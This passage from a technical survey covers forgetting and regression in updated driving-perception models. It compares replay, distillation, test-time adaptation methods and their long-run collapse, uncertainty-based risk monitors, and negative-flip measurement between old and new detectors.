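| Distorted colours | 16.2 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| Automatically chosen image changes | 15.1 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| Both conditions together | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Blurring, which removes fine detail, helped only a little, and not at all for fog. Distorting the colours helped much more, which suggests that the network forgot mainly because its first layers had adjusted to new colours and brightness. If those layers already tolerate such differences, the update should change them less.

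The network in the last row had learned both conditions before Kalb trained it further on the new one alone. It hardly forgot Cityscapes, so features that work in both conditions exist, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't learn them.

### Shifted normalisation statistics

Many vision networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring signals into a standard range. Such a layer turns a signal x into

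x̂ = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance, γ and β are learned weights, and ε again prevents division by zero. During training, the layer updates its stored mean with every batch of images:

μ_new = (1 − ρ) μ_old + ρ μ_batch

The variance follows the same rule, and ρ is normally 0.1. Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 on clear nights and 16 in snow, with a variance of 4 in both. After ten batches of snow images the stored mean is 13.9, and after fifty it is almost 16. Ignoring γ and β, a clear-night signal of 11 that used to become 0.5 now becomes about −2.5, even if every weight has stayed the same.

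Kalb isolated this effect by running images from both conditions through an updated network and recomputing the means and variances without changing the weights. The network was small and had been trained on Cityscapes, then on ACDC's night images. Fine-tuning had lowered its Cityscapes score from 68.4% to 37.1%, and the new statistics raised it to 47.2%, recovering about a third of the loss.

With EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, the score rose from 39.2% to 54.1%, recovering about half of what the network had lost. EWC doesn't penalise changes to the stored means and variances, so it had protected more than the initial 39.2% indicated. Repairing these values requires some images of the old condition, but no labels.

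### Replay and distillation

In replay, a developer saves some labelled images from the old condition and builds every training batch from equal numbers of old and new images. The saved images keep both the weights and the normalisation statistics suited to the old condition. In the night test, replay limited the Cityscapes loss to 10.2 points, compared with 31.3 for fine-tuning, and recomputing the statistics afterwards did not help further.

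In distillation, a frozen copy of the old model also processes each new image. Training then minimises

L = L_labels + λ L_copy

The first term penalises disagreement with the correct labels, the second penalises disagreement with the copy, and λ sets the balance between them. The method needs no old images. But after a change of weather, the copy performs badly, and the new model learns its mistakes. With distillation, the model still lost 28.2 points in the night test.

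Kalb compared these remedies on a small network that learned BDD100K, a varied collection of American drives by day and night, and then Cityscapes.

| Training method | BDD100K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections together | 57.0% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 33.1% | 72.3% |
| EWC | 46.0% | 67.2% |
| Distillation | 48.5% | 66.4% |
| Replay, 64 stored images | 47.0% | 71.1% |

Replay had the best average of the methods that protect against forgetting, although it used only 64 images, less than 1% of the 7,000 in BDD100K. With distillation, the network kept slightly more of its old ability but learned less of the new. Network size also matters. After fine-tuning, a network with 31 million weights scored about 16 points below joint training on BDD100K, while this one, with 1.2 million, scored 24 points below. The larger gap is a disadvantage for models small enough to train inside a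 car.

Which images developers store for replay can matter more than whether they use replay. Storing images with a middling loss raised the BDD100K score to 49.9%, but storing those with the highest loss lowered it to 27.8%, worse than no replay, because almost all of the highest-loss images were mislabeled. A developer who collects the model's worst failures for retraining could run into the same problem.

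Replacing stored images with artificial ones can also backfire. Muralidhara and colleagues generated 2,975 street scenes and had the old model label them. Some scenes were unrealistic and their labels wrong, and the Cityscapes score fell to 29.9%, against 41.6% with plain fine-tuning. (They also cite earlier work by Kalb and others as finding that distillation suits new conditions and replay suits new classes. Kalb's scores show the opposite.)

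### Separate statistics or separate models

If the normalisation statistics cause part of the problem, a developer can keep a separate set for each kind of weather. Mirza and colleagues freeze every weight of the clear-weather detector and pass a few unlabelled images from the new weather through it. They store the resulting means and variances and load them whenever that weather returns. Loading the original set restores the original detector exactly, so the clear-weather score stays at 91.7.

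Based on their averages, this appears to have raised the detector's score from about 26 to 41 in fog, 68 to 74 in rain and 22 to 32 in snow. Despite the forgetting, full fine-tuning ended with a higher average over all four conditions (76.2 against 59.7), but it averaged only 39.6 when limited to one pass through each new set of images. Keeping separate statistics is therefore a safe adjustment that takes few resources, but it can't teach the detector to recognise shapes it has never learned to see through snow.

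Muralidhara and colleagues train a whole segmentation model for each condition. Each condition also has a small autoencoder that reconstructs the camera image, and the system uses the model whose autoencoder has the lowest error. This selection step adds 3 to 6 milliseconds. It distinguished Cityscapes from ACDC without error, so nothing was forgotten. Among the five simulated conditions, it was right 77% of the time. It sent 46% of clear-day images to the rain model, but this hardly mattered because that model also handled clear days well. It recognised every night image, and the night score stayed at 77.8%.

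The car has to store a full model for each condition, and combinations such as a snowy night require still more models. A model trained on only one condition may also learn it badly. In Mirza and colleagues' test, a detector trained separately on fog scored about 22 in fog, lower than the clear-weather detector scored without any adaptation.

Mirza and colleagues found that using fog statistics in snow made detection worse, and they assume that the car knows the weather, perhaps from a rain sensor. In *TADIL*, Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2023) identify conditions without labels. They group images by the features that a large pretrained model extracts, and use a drift detector to decide when a new group has appeared. They report that, on real driving images, continual learning methods could do as well with these inferred conditions as with the true ones.

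### New classes and the background label

When an update adds a class, such as electric scooter riders, forgetting occurs at the other end of the network. Kalb studied this by training a network on everyday photographs with 15 classes, then adding five more. In the second stage, everything outside the five new classes is labelled as background, including people and buses, which contradicts what the network has learned. After fine-tuning, the network scored 4.6% on the earlier classes, compared with 55.7% for one trained on all 20 together.

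Joining the old and updated networks showed that the early layers had barely changed. In a network protected by a weight penalty, the signals still identified people until late in the decoder, the part that turns features into labels. One layer later, the same signals counted as background. The final layer was also biased towards the background and the newest classes.

Kalb used three further tests to separate the causes:

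- Retraining only the decoder, on all classes, raised the overall score from 9.0% to 27.9% after fine-tuning and from 23.8% to 35.1% after EWC. The earlier layers had kept much of what they knew, although they still confused buses with trains and cows with sheep.
- Removing every image with an old class from the second stage raised EWC's score on the earlier classes from 28.1% to 35.2%, so part of the damage came from the background label.
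- Changing the loss so that "background" could also mean any old class raised the same score to 48.2%, with the old classes still in the images.

The changed loss adds the probabilities of the old classes to that of the background. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 70% probability of being a person, 10% of being background and 20% of being a sheep, a new class. If the pixel is labeled background, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. The changed loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so training puts little pressure on the network to stop recognizing the person.

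Distillation helps much more when a model learns new classes than when the weather changes. The frozen copy of the earlier model recognises people in the new images and supplies the missing labels. After three stages of training on Cityscapes, fine-tuning scored 31.1% over all classes, replay 43.3% and distillation on the unlabelled pixels 63.9%, compared with 70.8% for joint training. Adding replay to distillation lowered the score to 57.7%, probably because later classes were labelled as background in the stored images.

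However, distillation can rehearse only the objects that appear in the new footage. When the old classes were absent from the photographs, distillation's score on them fell from 44.4% to 35.9%, while replay's rose from 42.2% to 48.2%. Snow footage will contain many cars but may contain no wheelchair users, so a developer would need stored images of them.

### Three-dimensional detection and rare classes

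In *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting*, Schischka, Gosala and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses camera images to locate objects in three dimensions and predict their paths over the next six seconds. It learned seven classes one at a time, from the most to the least common: cars, pedestrians, trucks, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles and buses. Without protection against forgetting, it could not detect cars at all by the end of training.

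In their remedy, the old model labels the old classes in the new footage. A second model, trained on images and text, outlines the objects it finds. The method projects points from each three-dimensional detection onto the image and accepts the detection if more than half of them fall inside a matching outline. It also replays 30 stored sequences. The final detection score for cars was 52.3%, compared with 59.6% for joint training, and the average over all classes was 29.2%, compared with 37.1%. Joint training had more footage to learn from, so forgetting accounts for only part of these gaps.

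Rarer classes tended to lose more in later updates. Because the classes were learned in order from common to rare, the effect of rarity can't be separated from that of position in the sequence. But later classes go through fewer updates and should therefore lose less, so rarity is a plausible cause. Only a test with a different order could separate the two effects.

In their results, the model became more confident with each update and reported more objects that weren't there. Average precision barely reflects this because it depends mainly on how detections rank. On forecasts for cars, a version without the outline check and replay scored 27.3% by average precision, close to the full method's 30.0%. On a measure that penalises every false detection above a set confidence, it scored 19.8% and the full method scored 39.3%. More and more false detections would likewise pass a monitor with a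 fixed confidence threshold.

### Keeping all the data and retraining from scratch

In the weather tests, a model trained on all the data at once did better on the first condition than any model trained in stages. A developer who has kept all the labelled footage could therefore retrain from scratch at each update, and may not need continual learning.

Updating a network can cost less than retraining it on all the data. *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates* (2023) compared the two options for a network that classifies program files as malicious or harmless. Each month supplied about four million training examples. Sanders and Harang trained a network on five months of data, updated it with four more months one at a time, and compared it with a network trained on all nine months at once.

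Updating on new data alone made the network worse on older files. Penalizing weight changes reduced forgetting but also reduced learning. The best method combined EWC with replay, adding one old example for every new one, and very nearly matched the fully retrained network. In the ninth month, each pass with this method covers eight million examples, compared with 36 million for full retraining. For the same number of passes, the update therefore takes less than a quarter of the computation, not counting the small amount EWC adds, and that fraction shrinks as the archive grows.

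The saving in computation should carry over to a perception model. The accuracy may not, because snow can alter almost every pixel of an image at once, whereas malware changes from month to month. Replay also needs access to old data, so these results don't help a developer who has none.

Bravo-Rocca and colleagues argue that privacy, storage and computing limits rule out saving everything a system encounters. A car that learns on board has little room to store old footage, and that footage may have to stay in the car. Schischka and colleagues point out that adding a class such as scooters also creates labelling work, since someone would have to mark every scooter in the old footage and every object from the old classes in the new footage before joint training could begin.

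For a manufacturer that trains centrally on its own labelled recordings, the objection is largely right when only the weather changes. Full retraining is safer if the manufacturer can afford it, and replay from the complete archive is a cheaper substitute. The manufacturer has to check the monitor again after either one.

### Scores for pedestrians at night

Averages make it hard to tell how any of these remedies would affect a model's ability to recognize pedestrians at night. Kalb and Muralidhara and colleagues report night scores averaged over all classes. With 19 classes, if the score for people fell from 70% to 30%, the average would drop by only 2.1 points. The score also counts pixels, so one person close to the camera can outweigh several in the distance.

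Mirza and colleagues plot results for cars, pedestrians and cyclists separately, but average each class's results over the conditions encountered so far. They found cyclists hardest to detect in thick fog and singled out pedestrians for further research. Almost all their images were taken in bright daylight. Schischka and colleagues also report results for pedestrians, but don't separate day from night.

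A developer could separately measure how well a model finds people in night images before and after an update, but public datasets are small for this purpose. The ACDC validation set has 406 images across four conditions, or roughly 100 at night. Even if every night image showed a person and the developer simply counted the images in which the model found everyone, the sampling margin given earlier for certified updates would be about 12 percentage points.

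## Long-run tests: models that adapt themselves without labels

Before a developer can retrain a detector to find people in snow, someone has to collect and label footage, and the detector keeps missing people in the meantime. Test-time adaptation avoids this delay by updating the model's weights during use, based on the unlabelled images the camera is already recording. The car relies on each small update before anyone has tested it. Two cars that left the factory with the same detector would have different ones after a few hours on different roads.

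### How a model trains on its own predictions

*Tent* (2020), which later methods build on, replaces the missing labels with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, so lowering the entropy makes the model more confident. Tent recomputes the batch normalisation statistics from the incoming images and trains only the layers' γ and β to lower the entropy. Making predictions more confident mostly helps if most of them are already right.

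But the method treats wrong predictions the same way. Let z be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the class that is ahead. A training step that acted on the logits directly would change z by

Δz = η z p (1 − p)

The change has the same sign as z, so it always raises the probability of the class that is already more likely. Suppose the detector gives "background" a probability of 0.6 for a pedestrian in snow. With η = 1, ten steps raise that to 0.90. A monitor that raises an alarm when the probability is below 0.7 would stop after the fourth step, even though the detector still misses the pedestrian.

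In a real network, each step also affects similar images, so the mistake spreads. A model can reach zero entropy, the lowest possible, by assigning every image to the same class with complete certainty. *CAMA* (2026) describes how this happens in models that combine images and text. Damaged images produce less varied features, which biases the predictions, and lowering the entropy amplifies the bias until the model collapses.

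### CoTTA and EATA

Two methods from 2022 tried to make longer adaptation safe. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, which trains the model, called the student, to agree with a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

β is usually 0.999. CoTTA can also average the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image. Both kinds of averaging are meant to give the student fewer wrong answers to learn from. To prevent forgetting, CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. At that rate, about 37% of the weights would still not have been restored after 1,000 steps.

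EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), skips images whose predictions are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. It also penalises changes to weights that matter for the original data, as EWC does. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), explains that EATA estimates each weight's importance once, before adaptation starts, using the model's own predictions on images from the original conditions.

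Only CoTTA's restoration and EATA's penalty directly protect old abilities. The averaging and the skipping are meant to limit errors in training, but skipping uncertain images doesn't keep out confident mistakes. EATA skips images whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum. With two classes, it would skip the pedestrian scored as background at 0.6 but train on one scored as background at 0.95.

### The RDumb test

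*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these methods keep working over long runs. The usual test showed a model 15 kinds of image damage one after another, with abrupt changes between them, for a total of 750,000 images. The paper replaced it with Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), which uses 7.5 million images per run, equivalent to about 208 hours of driving with a car camera that records ten images a second.

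Each CCC image has two kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and one gradually fades as the other grows. The test adjusts their strengths so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays near 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty level, so a fall in an adapting model's accuracy comes from the adaptation, not from harder images. The three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orders of damage combine to give 27 runs.

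Press and colleagues define a model as collapsed when its accuracy is below that of the unadapted model. Their method, RDumb, adapts with ETA (EATA without the penalty) and restores all the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table shows average accuracy for a standard network.

| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
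| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA and ETA looked safe in the shorter test but collapsed in the longer one. Three other methods also ended below the unadapted network at every level of CCC. EATA did not collapse with this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% at the medium level, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. In the table, EATA differs from ETA only in its penalty on weight changes, so the penalty clearly helps, but not with every network.

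Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch, without training any weights, never caused a collapse. Mirza and colleagues take a similar precaution by keeping separate statistics for each kind of weather.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly. Its accuracy peaks after about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it rose, so a reset loses little accuracy. Resetting also limits forgetting, since whatever the model loses comes back within 1,000 steps. But with one of the nine networks tested, RDumb did worse at the hard level than no adaptation, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%.

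### Later methods

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why an averaged teacher only delays collapse. With β at 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The rest comes from the student, including its mistakes. These mistakes make the teacher's answers worse, and the student gets worse by learning from them.

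Their remedy is to keep the teacher fixed, so its answers are still sometimes wrong but do not get worse. They trained a network with CoTTA's loss on the 15 kinds of damage. With an averaged teacher, its accuracy was 27.3% over one pass through the images and 7.9% over twenty. With a fixed teacher, it was 28.8% and 31.3%. The unadapted network's accuracy was 18.0%. They also compared the original and fixed-teacher versions of four methods on five long tests, at two batch sizes. The original versions ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases, and the fixed-teacher versions did so in three.

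A fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. Over the twenty passes, it reduced full CoTTA's average accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. But without the fixed teacher, CoTTA's share of negative flips, counted against the original model, rose with every pass, whereas with it the share stayed level. On CCC, with 64 images per batch, none of the four fixed-teacher versions did better than recomputing the normalisation statistics, which scored 27.3%, while RDumb scored 37.0%.

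Periodic resets also have a weakness, because they happen at fixed intervals regardless of how close the model is to collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when its predictions concentrate on fewer classes than they have recently. The reset starts with the layers nearest the output and covers more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. Adding this reset to a method called ROID gave a score of 22.2% at CCC's hard level, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets and 12.5% for ROID alone. When the researchers made the length of each kind of damage unpredictable, periodic resets scored slightly lower than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%), while their method scored 21.6%.

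In the same tests, several newer methods still scored below the unadapted network at the hard level. CMF, for example, scored 49.3% at the easy level and 0.9% at the hard one. EATA scored 0.8% at the hard level, where Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%, so results can depend heavily on the implementation. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) presents a method that adapts to one image at a time. It warns that the model can collapse onto a few classes, and it includes a detector and a reset for that case.

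The more durable methods all keep the original weights, either to return to them, to use them as a fixed teacher or to penalise changes from them. This is a reason for a car to store the deployed model alongside the adapting one. But the tests measure only average accuracy on damaged photographs, so they don't show how well the model still works on a clear night. If a detector stopped recognising one rare class, the concentration that Lim and colleagues measure might hardly change.

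### An alarm for an adapting model

Since no method rules out failure, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking the adapting model's average error rate since adaptation began and raising an alarm when it has probably exceeded a limit. The limit is the original model's error rate on labelled images plus a tolerance, for example 20% plus 5 points.

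An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every batch, would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Schirmer and colleagues use a sequential test, whose margins of error are wide enough to hold at all steps simultaneously. The test raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the average error exceeds the highest plausible value of the limit. In their experiments, the probability of any false alarm during the whole run is guaranteed to be at most 20%.

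Since the incoming images have no labels, the monitor uses the model's uncertainty, 1 minus its largest probability. It flags an image when the uncertainty is above a threshold, and then relies on the inequality

error rate ≥ share of incoming images flagged − share of labelled images flagged but correct

If the monitor flags 40% of the incoming images, and the original model's flagged but correct predictions make up 8% of the labelled images, the error rate is at least 32%, which is above the 25% limit before allowing for sampling error. After every adaptation step, the monitor runs the new model on the same 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and chooses a new threshold. It needs a new one because methods such as Tent lower the model's uncertainty whether or not the model has improved.

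The inequality holds only under an assumption:

incoming images flagged but correct ≤ labelled images flagged but correct + incoming images unflagged but wrong

All three terms are shares, and those for incoming images are averages over the run. The assumption fails if snow makes the model less confident but it still gets most images right, and the monitor may then raise a false alarm. Checking the assumption requires labels for the incoming images. When Schirmer and colleagues checked it, it held most of the time for adapting models, with slight violations early in some runs.

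With strong image noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method in the main comparison, and it raised no alarm on two sets of images where the error rate stayed below the limit. The researchers also made a model collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate. The model soon put every image in one class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

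### When the model and its alarm drift together

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. The monitor doesn't flag confident mistakes, so they make the assumption easier to satisfy but also go undetected. For example, adaptation might make the model so confident that the monitor flags only 10% of incoming images, even though half the predictions are wrong. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the calculation would show only that the error rate is at least 2%, so no alarm would go off.

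The monitor probably caught the collapsed model because of the labelled images. A model that puts everything in one class gets nearly all of them wrong, so the best threshold for finding its errors flags almost every image. The labelled images reveal a failure only if it also appears in the original conditions. A model that fails only in snow may be confidently wrong there while still doing well on every labelled image.

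This is a reason to trust an alarm more than the absence of one. Schirmer and colleagues found that, for methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed to go off under severe image noise. They had to replace uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype. A developer would have to know in advance which signal suits which method.

The monitor is also slow to respond because it averages over the whole run. If a model's error rate is 20% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 60%, the average takes about 1,430 more batches to reach 25%, even with perfect labels.

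Even the false-alarm guarantee is doubtful for video, because it requires independent images and consecutive frames are nearly identical. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a different sequential test, used on models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, where the true values arrive later. In simulations with nothing wrong, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the labels were independent, and in 58 or 59 when successive labels overlapped. Using only widely spaced data restored the guarantee in the simplest case, which suggests that spacing out video frames may help too.

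Their models also adapted to a lasting change so quickly that the monitored errors returned to normal, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. A car could run the original detector alongside the adapted one and check whether they disagree. Lim and colleagues already calculate how often the two versions disagree, but they use it to tune the adaptation. Disagreement shows that the model has changed, which the adapted model's confidence may not show, but it doesn't show which version is right.

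To find out which version is right, someone has to label some of the incoming images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a few true labels to correct the bias in the model's predictions on many unlabelled images. Confident mistakes would then count as errors if they were in the labelled sample. The sample would have to be large to catch rare failures. If the model misses a person in 1 of every 1,000 images, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no such miss.

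## Case-by-case comparison of the old and the new model

With labelled images, a developer can also check an update before release by running the old and the new model on the same images and counting the negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) over N test cases as

NFR = (cases where the old answer is right and the new answer is wrong) / N

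Positive flips are cases that only the new model gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. A gain of two points can therefore mean that the update corrected 2% of cases and introduced no new errors, or that it corrected 12% and introduced errors in another 10%.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer tests the snow update on 10,000 images, of which the old detector gets 9,000 right. The update corrects 500 errors and introduces 300 new ones, so the new detector gets 9,200 right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the negative flip rate is 3%.

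Suppose that 40 of the 300 new errors are on the 100 images of pedestrians at night. If the old detector found the person in 90 of those images and the update corrects none of its ten misses, the new detector finds the person in only 50. Accuracy on the remaining 9,900 images rises from 90% to 92.4%.

The 92% accuracy and the 3% flip rate don't show this loss, because both would be the same if the flips were spread evenly. The flip rate is 40% for pedestrians at night and 2.6% everywhere else. The developer has to look at the flipped images. A person can go through 300 images by hand and may notice a pattern that nobody thought to score separately, such as unlit crossings.

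### How often upgrades cause negative flips

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared two copies of the ResNet-152 network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images.

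The table shows their results for several kinds of upgrade, without any measure to prevent flips.

| Change | Error before | Error after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as much data | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Larger network and more data | 35.34% | 23.81% | 3.56% |
| 500 additional classes | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

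The last row counts only images from the original 500 classes. Even replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152, a much newer and stronger network, still gave a flip rate of 3%.

These classifiers make far more errors than a released detector should, and the flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate. To compare models of different accuracy, Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the value expected if the two models made their errors independently:

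relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate)

For the network trained again on the same data, the ratio is 0.0644 / (0.6976 × 0.3029), or 30%. If the ratio were the same for a detector with a 2% error rate, retraining it would cause new errors on about 6 in every 1,000 images. That assumption would need testing.

### Why negative flips are not the same as forgetting

Forgetting cannot explain the differences between the two ResNet-152 copies, because they were trained on the same data and neither started from the other's weights. Training can produce many different sets of weights with about the same average error but with errors on different images.

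Retraining from scratch on all the footage, which did best in the weather tests, therefore prevents forgetting but not negative flips. In the test with twice as much data, continuing to train from the old weights gave fewer negative flips than retraining from scratch (3.28% compared with 3.98%). But it also corrected fewer errors, and its final error rate was higher (24.92% compared with 23.65%).

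Adding classes can also cause losses without forgetting. The network with 500 additional classes had twice as many possible answers to choose from. Its error rate on the original classes rose by more than four points, even though it was trained on all the old images as well as the new ones.

A developer could estimate how much of the loss is forgetting by training another copy of the old detector on old footage alone, for as many steps as the snow update took. If that copy flips 1% of clear-night images from right to wrong and the snow update flips 6%, ordinary variation between training runs explains little of the loss.

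### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues use the term "positive-congruent training" for training that aims to reduce both the error rate and the negative flip rate. They first tried giving more weight to the labels of images that the old model got right. This lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

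Focal distillation differs from ordinary distillation in putting most of the emphasis on images that the old model got right. With z for a model's logits, training minimises

L = L_labels + Σ w(x) · ½ ‖z_new(x) − z_old(x)‖²

The weight w(x) is α + β if the old model was right about image x and α if it was wrong. The main tests use α = 1 and β = 5, so copying the old logits counts six times as much on images the old model got right as on images it got wrong. The next table shows the effect on the smaller network, retrained on the same data.

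| Training method | Error of the new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Distillation on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Distillation only where the old model was right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Leaving out the images that the old model got wrong made distillation less effective. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can avoid flips. Too much emphasis on the images the old model got right also made the results worse. With β = 20, the flip rate rose to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

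Focal distillation lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points here, but by much more in an upgrade to a larger network with more data. There it reduced the flip rate from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%. The share of images corrected by the upgrade fell from about 15% to 10%, so the method lost more than four corrections for every new error it avoided. That could still be worthwhile if the avoided errors were missed pedestrians and the lost corrections were trivial. With 500 additional classes, focal distillation hardly helped, reducing the flip rate from 8.05% to 7.37%.

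In all these tests, the new model's training data included the old model's training data. A developer with only snow footage could use focal distillation to keep the old detector's correct answers in snow. This would avoid some of the copied mistakes that Kalb found with ordinary distillation, but training on that footage would not directly protect detection on clear nights.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the logits of several separately trained networks. In the table above, both the old and the new version were ensembles of 16 networks. As the ensembles grew, the flip rate kept falling after accuracy had levelled off.

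Averaging several networks makes the answers more consistent from one training run to the next, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that the margin for an image, the correct class's logit minus the strongest rival's, averages 0.5 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single network gets the image wrong 31% of the time, so the chance of a negative flip, where the old network is right and its replacement is wrong, is 0.69 × 0.31, or 21%. Averaging 16 independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, so the ensemble is wrong 2.3% of the time and the chance of a negative flip falls to 2.2%. For an image with an average margin of −0.5, the chance of a negative flip falls just as much, but because both the old and the new ensemble nearly always get the image wrong.

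Yan and colleagues think ensembles take too much computation for large-scale use, since 16 networks need about 16 times as much as one. The benefit they measured also required the old version to be an ensemble, so a developer who has already released a single network can't get it. A car that can run two networks could instead keep the old one and use it to reject some of the new one's answers.

### Robustness flips

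Comparing the old and new models on fixed images can miss a loss that appears only when the images change slightly. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) looks for images where such alterations failed against the old model but succeed against the updated one, and calls these cases robustness negative flips.

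In the tests, an attack program may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It first searches for a change that fools the old model, then searches separately for one that fools the new model, because the two models can have different weak points. An image counts as a robustness flip if the first search fails and the second succeeds.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven classifiers designed to resist these attacks, using 2,000 small photographs. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, attacks succeeded on some images where they had failed against the old one. Very few images were both ordinary flips and robustness flips, so in most robustness flips the new classifier must have recognised the unaltered image, and an ordinary comparison would have missed the problem. But failing to find a harmful change to an image doesn't prove that none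 exists, so the old classifier may already have been vulnerable on some of the images counted as robustness flips.

Their remedy trains the new model on adversarial examples to give the correct label, to agree with an existing, more robust model, and to agree with the old model wherever the old model resists the attack. It limited both kinds of flip better than the methods they compared it with.

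Angioni and colleagues also prove that a model can still learn under a limit on flips. As the number of training examples n grows, the model's expected error approaches that of the best model that respects the limit, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, so it does not cover clear nights if a developer trains the model only on snow.

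### Case-level forgetting in trajectory prediction

The same comparison works for models that predict how road users will move as they react to one another. In *Toward zero-forget continual learning for interactive trajectory prediction*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that continual learning methods often forget some of the cases they have learned, a problem the researchers call case-level forgetting.

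The average prediction error can stay the same even when some predictions get worse. For example, if an update reduces the error of nine predictions by 0.1 metres each and increases the error of the tenth by 0.9 metres, the average doesn't change. A predicted path is never exactly right, so counting lost cases requires a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 metres, a prediction whose error grows from 1.9 to 2.1 metres counts as lost, but one whose error grows from 2.5 to 9 metres does not, because it was already wrong. A developer should therefore also list the cases whose error increased the most.

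To prevent such losses, Li and colleagues' system adds a new expert, a separate predictor, when a comparison between models indicates that it needs one. An autoencoder then selects the expert whose training best matches the current situation. The system forgot nothing when it was given the task each case belonged to. Without that information, it still forgot much less than before, but zero forgetting was no longer guaranteed. Even a perfectly preserved expert is no use if the system selects another one, as happened with some of Muralidhara and colleagues' weather models. The comparison should therefore cover the whole system, including the selection step. The same applies to driving scenarios that an old planner passed and an updated one fails.

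### Alarms lost in an update

A negative flip is less dangerous if the monitor flags it. Yan and colleagues used an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty of each test image and found that negative flips tended to have high uncertainty, but their values overlapped too much with those of other images to separate the two groups clearly. A monitor that relies on uncertainty would probably catch some negative flips and miss others, so the developer should count the missed ones separately.

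The flip rate also leaves out failures that both versions share. In the example with 10,000 images, the new detector makes 800 errors, of which 300 are new and 500 were also made by the old detector. Suppose the old monitor raised an alarm on 400 of those 500 and the new monitor does so on only 350. Then at least 50 failures that used to trigger an alarm no longer do. To find them, the developer has to save the old monitor's alarms as well as the old model's answers.

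### What a clean regression test can establish

In software development, a regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. Suppose the updated detector goes through n independent test cases without a single new failure. If its true rate of new failures is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

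p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

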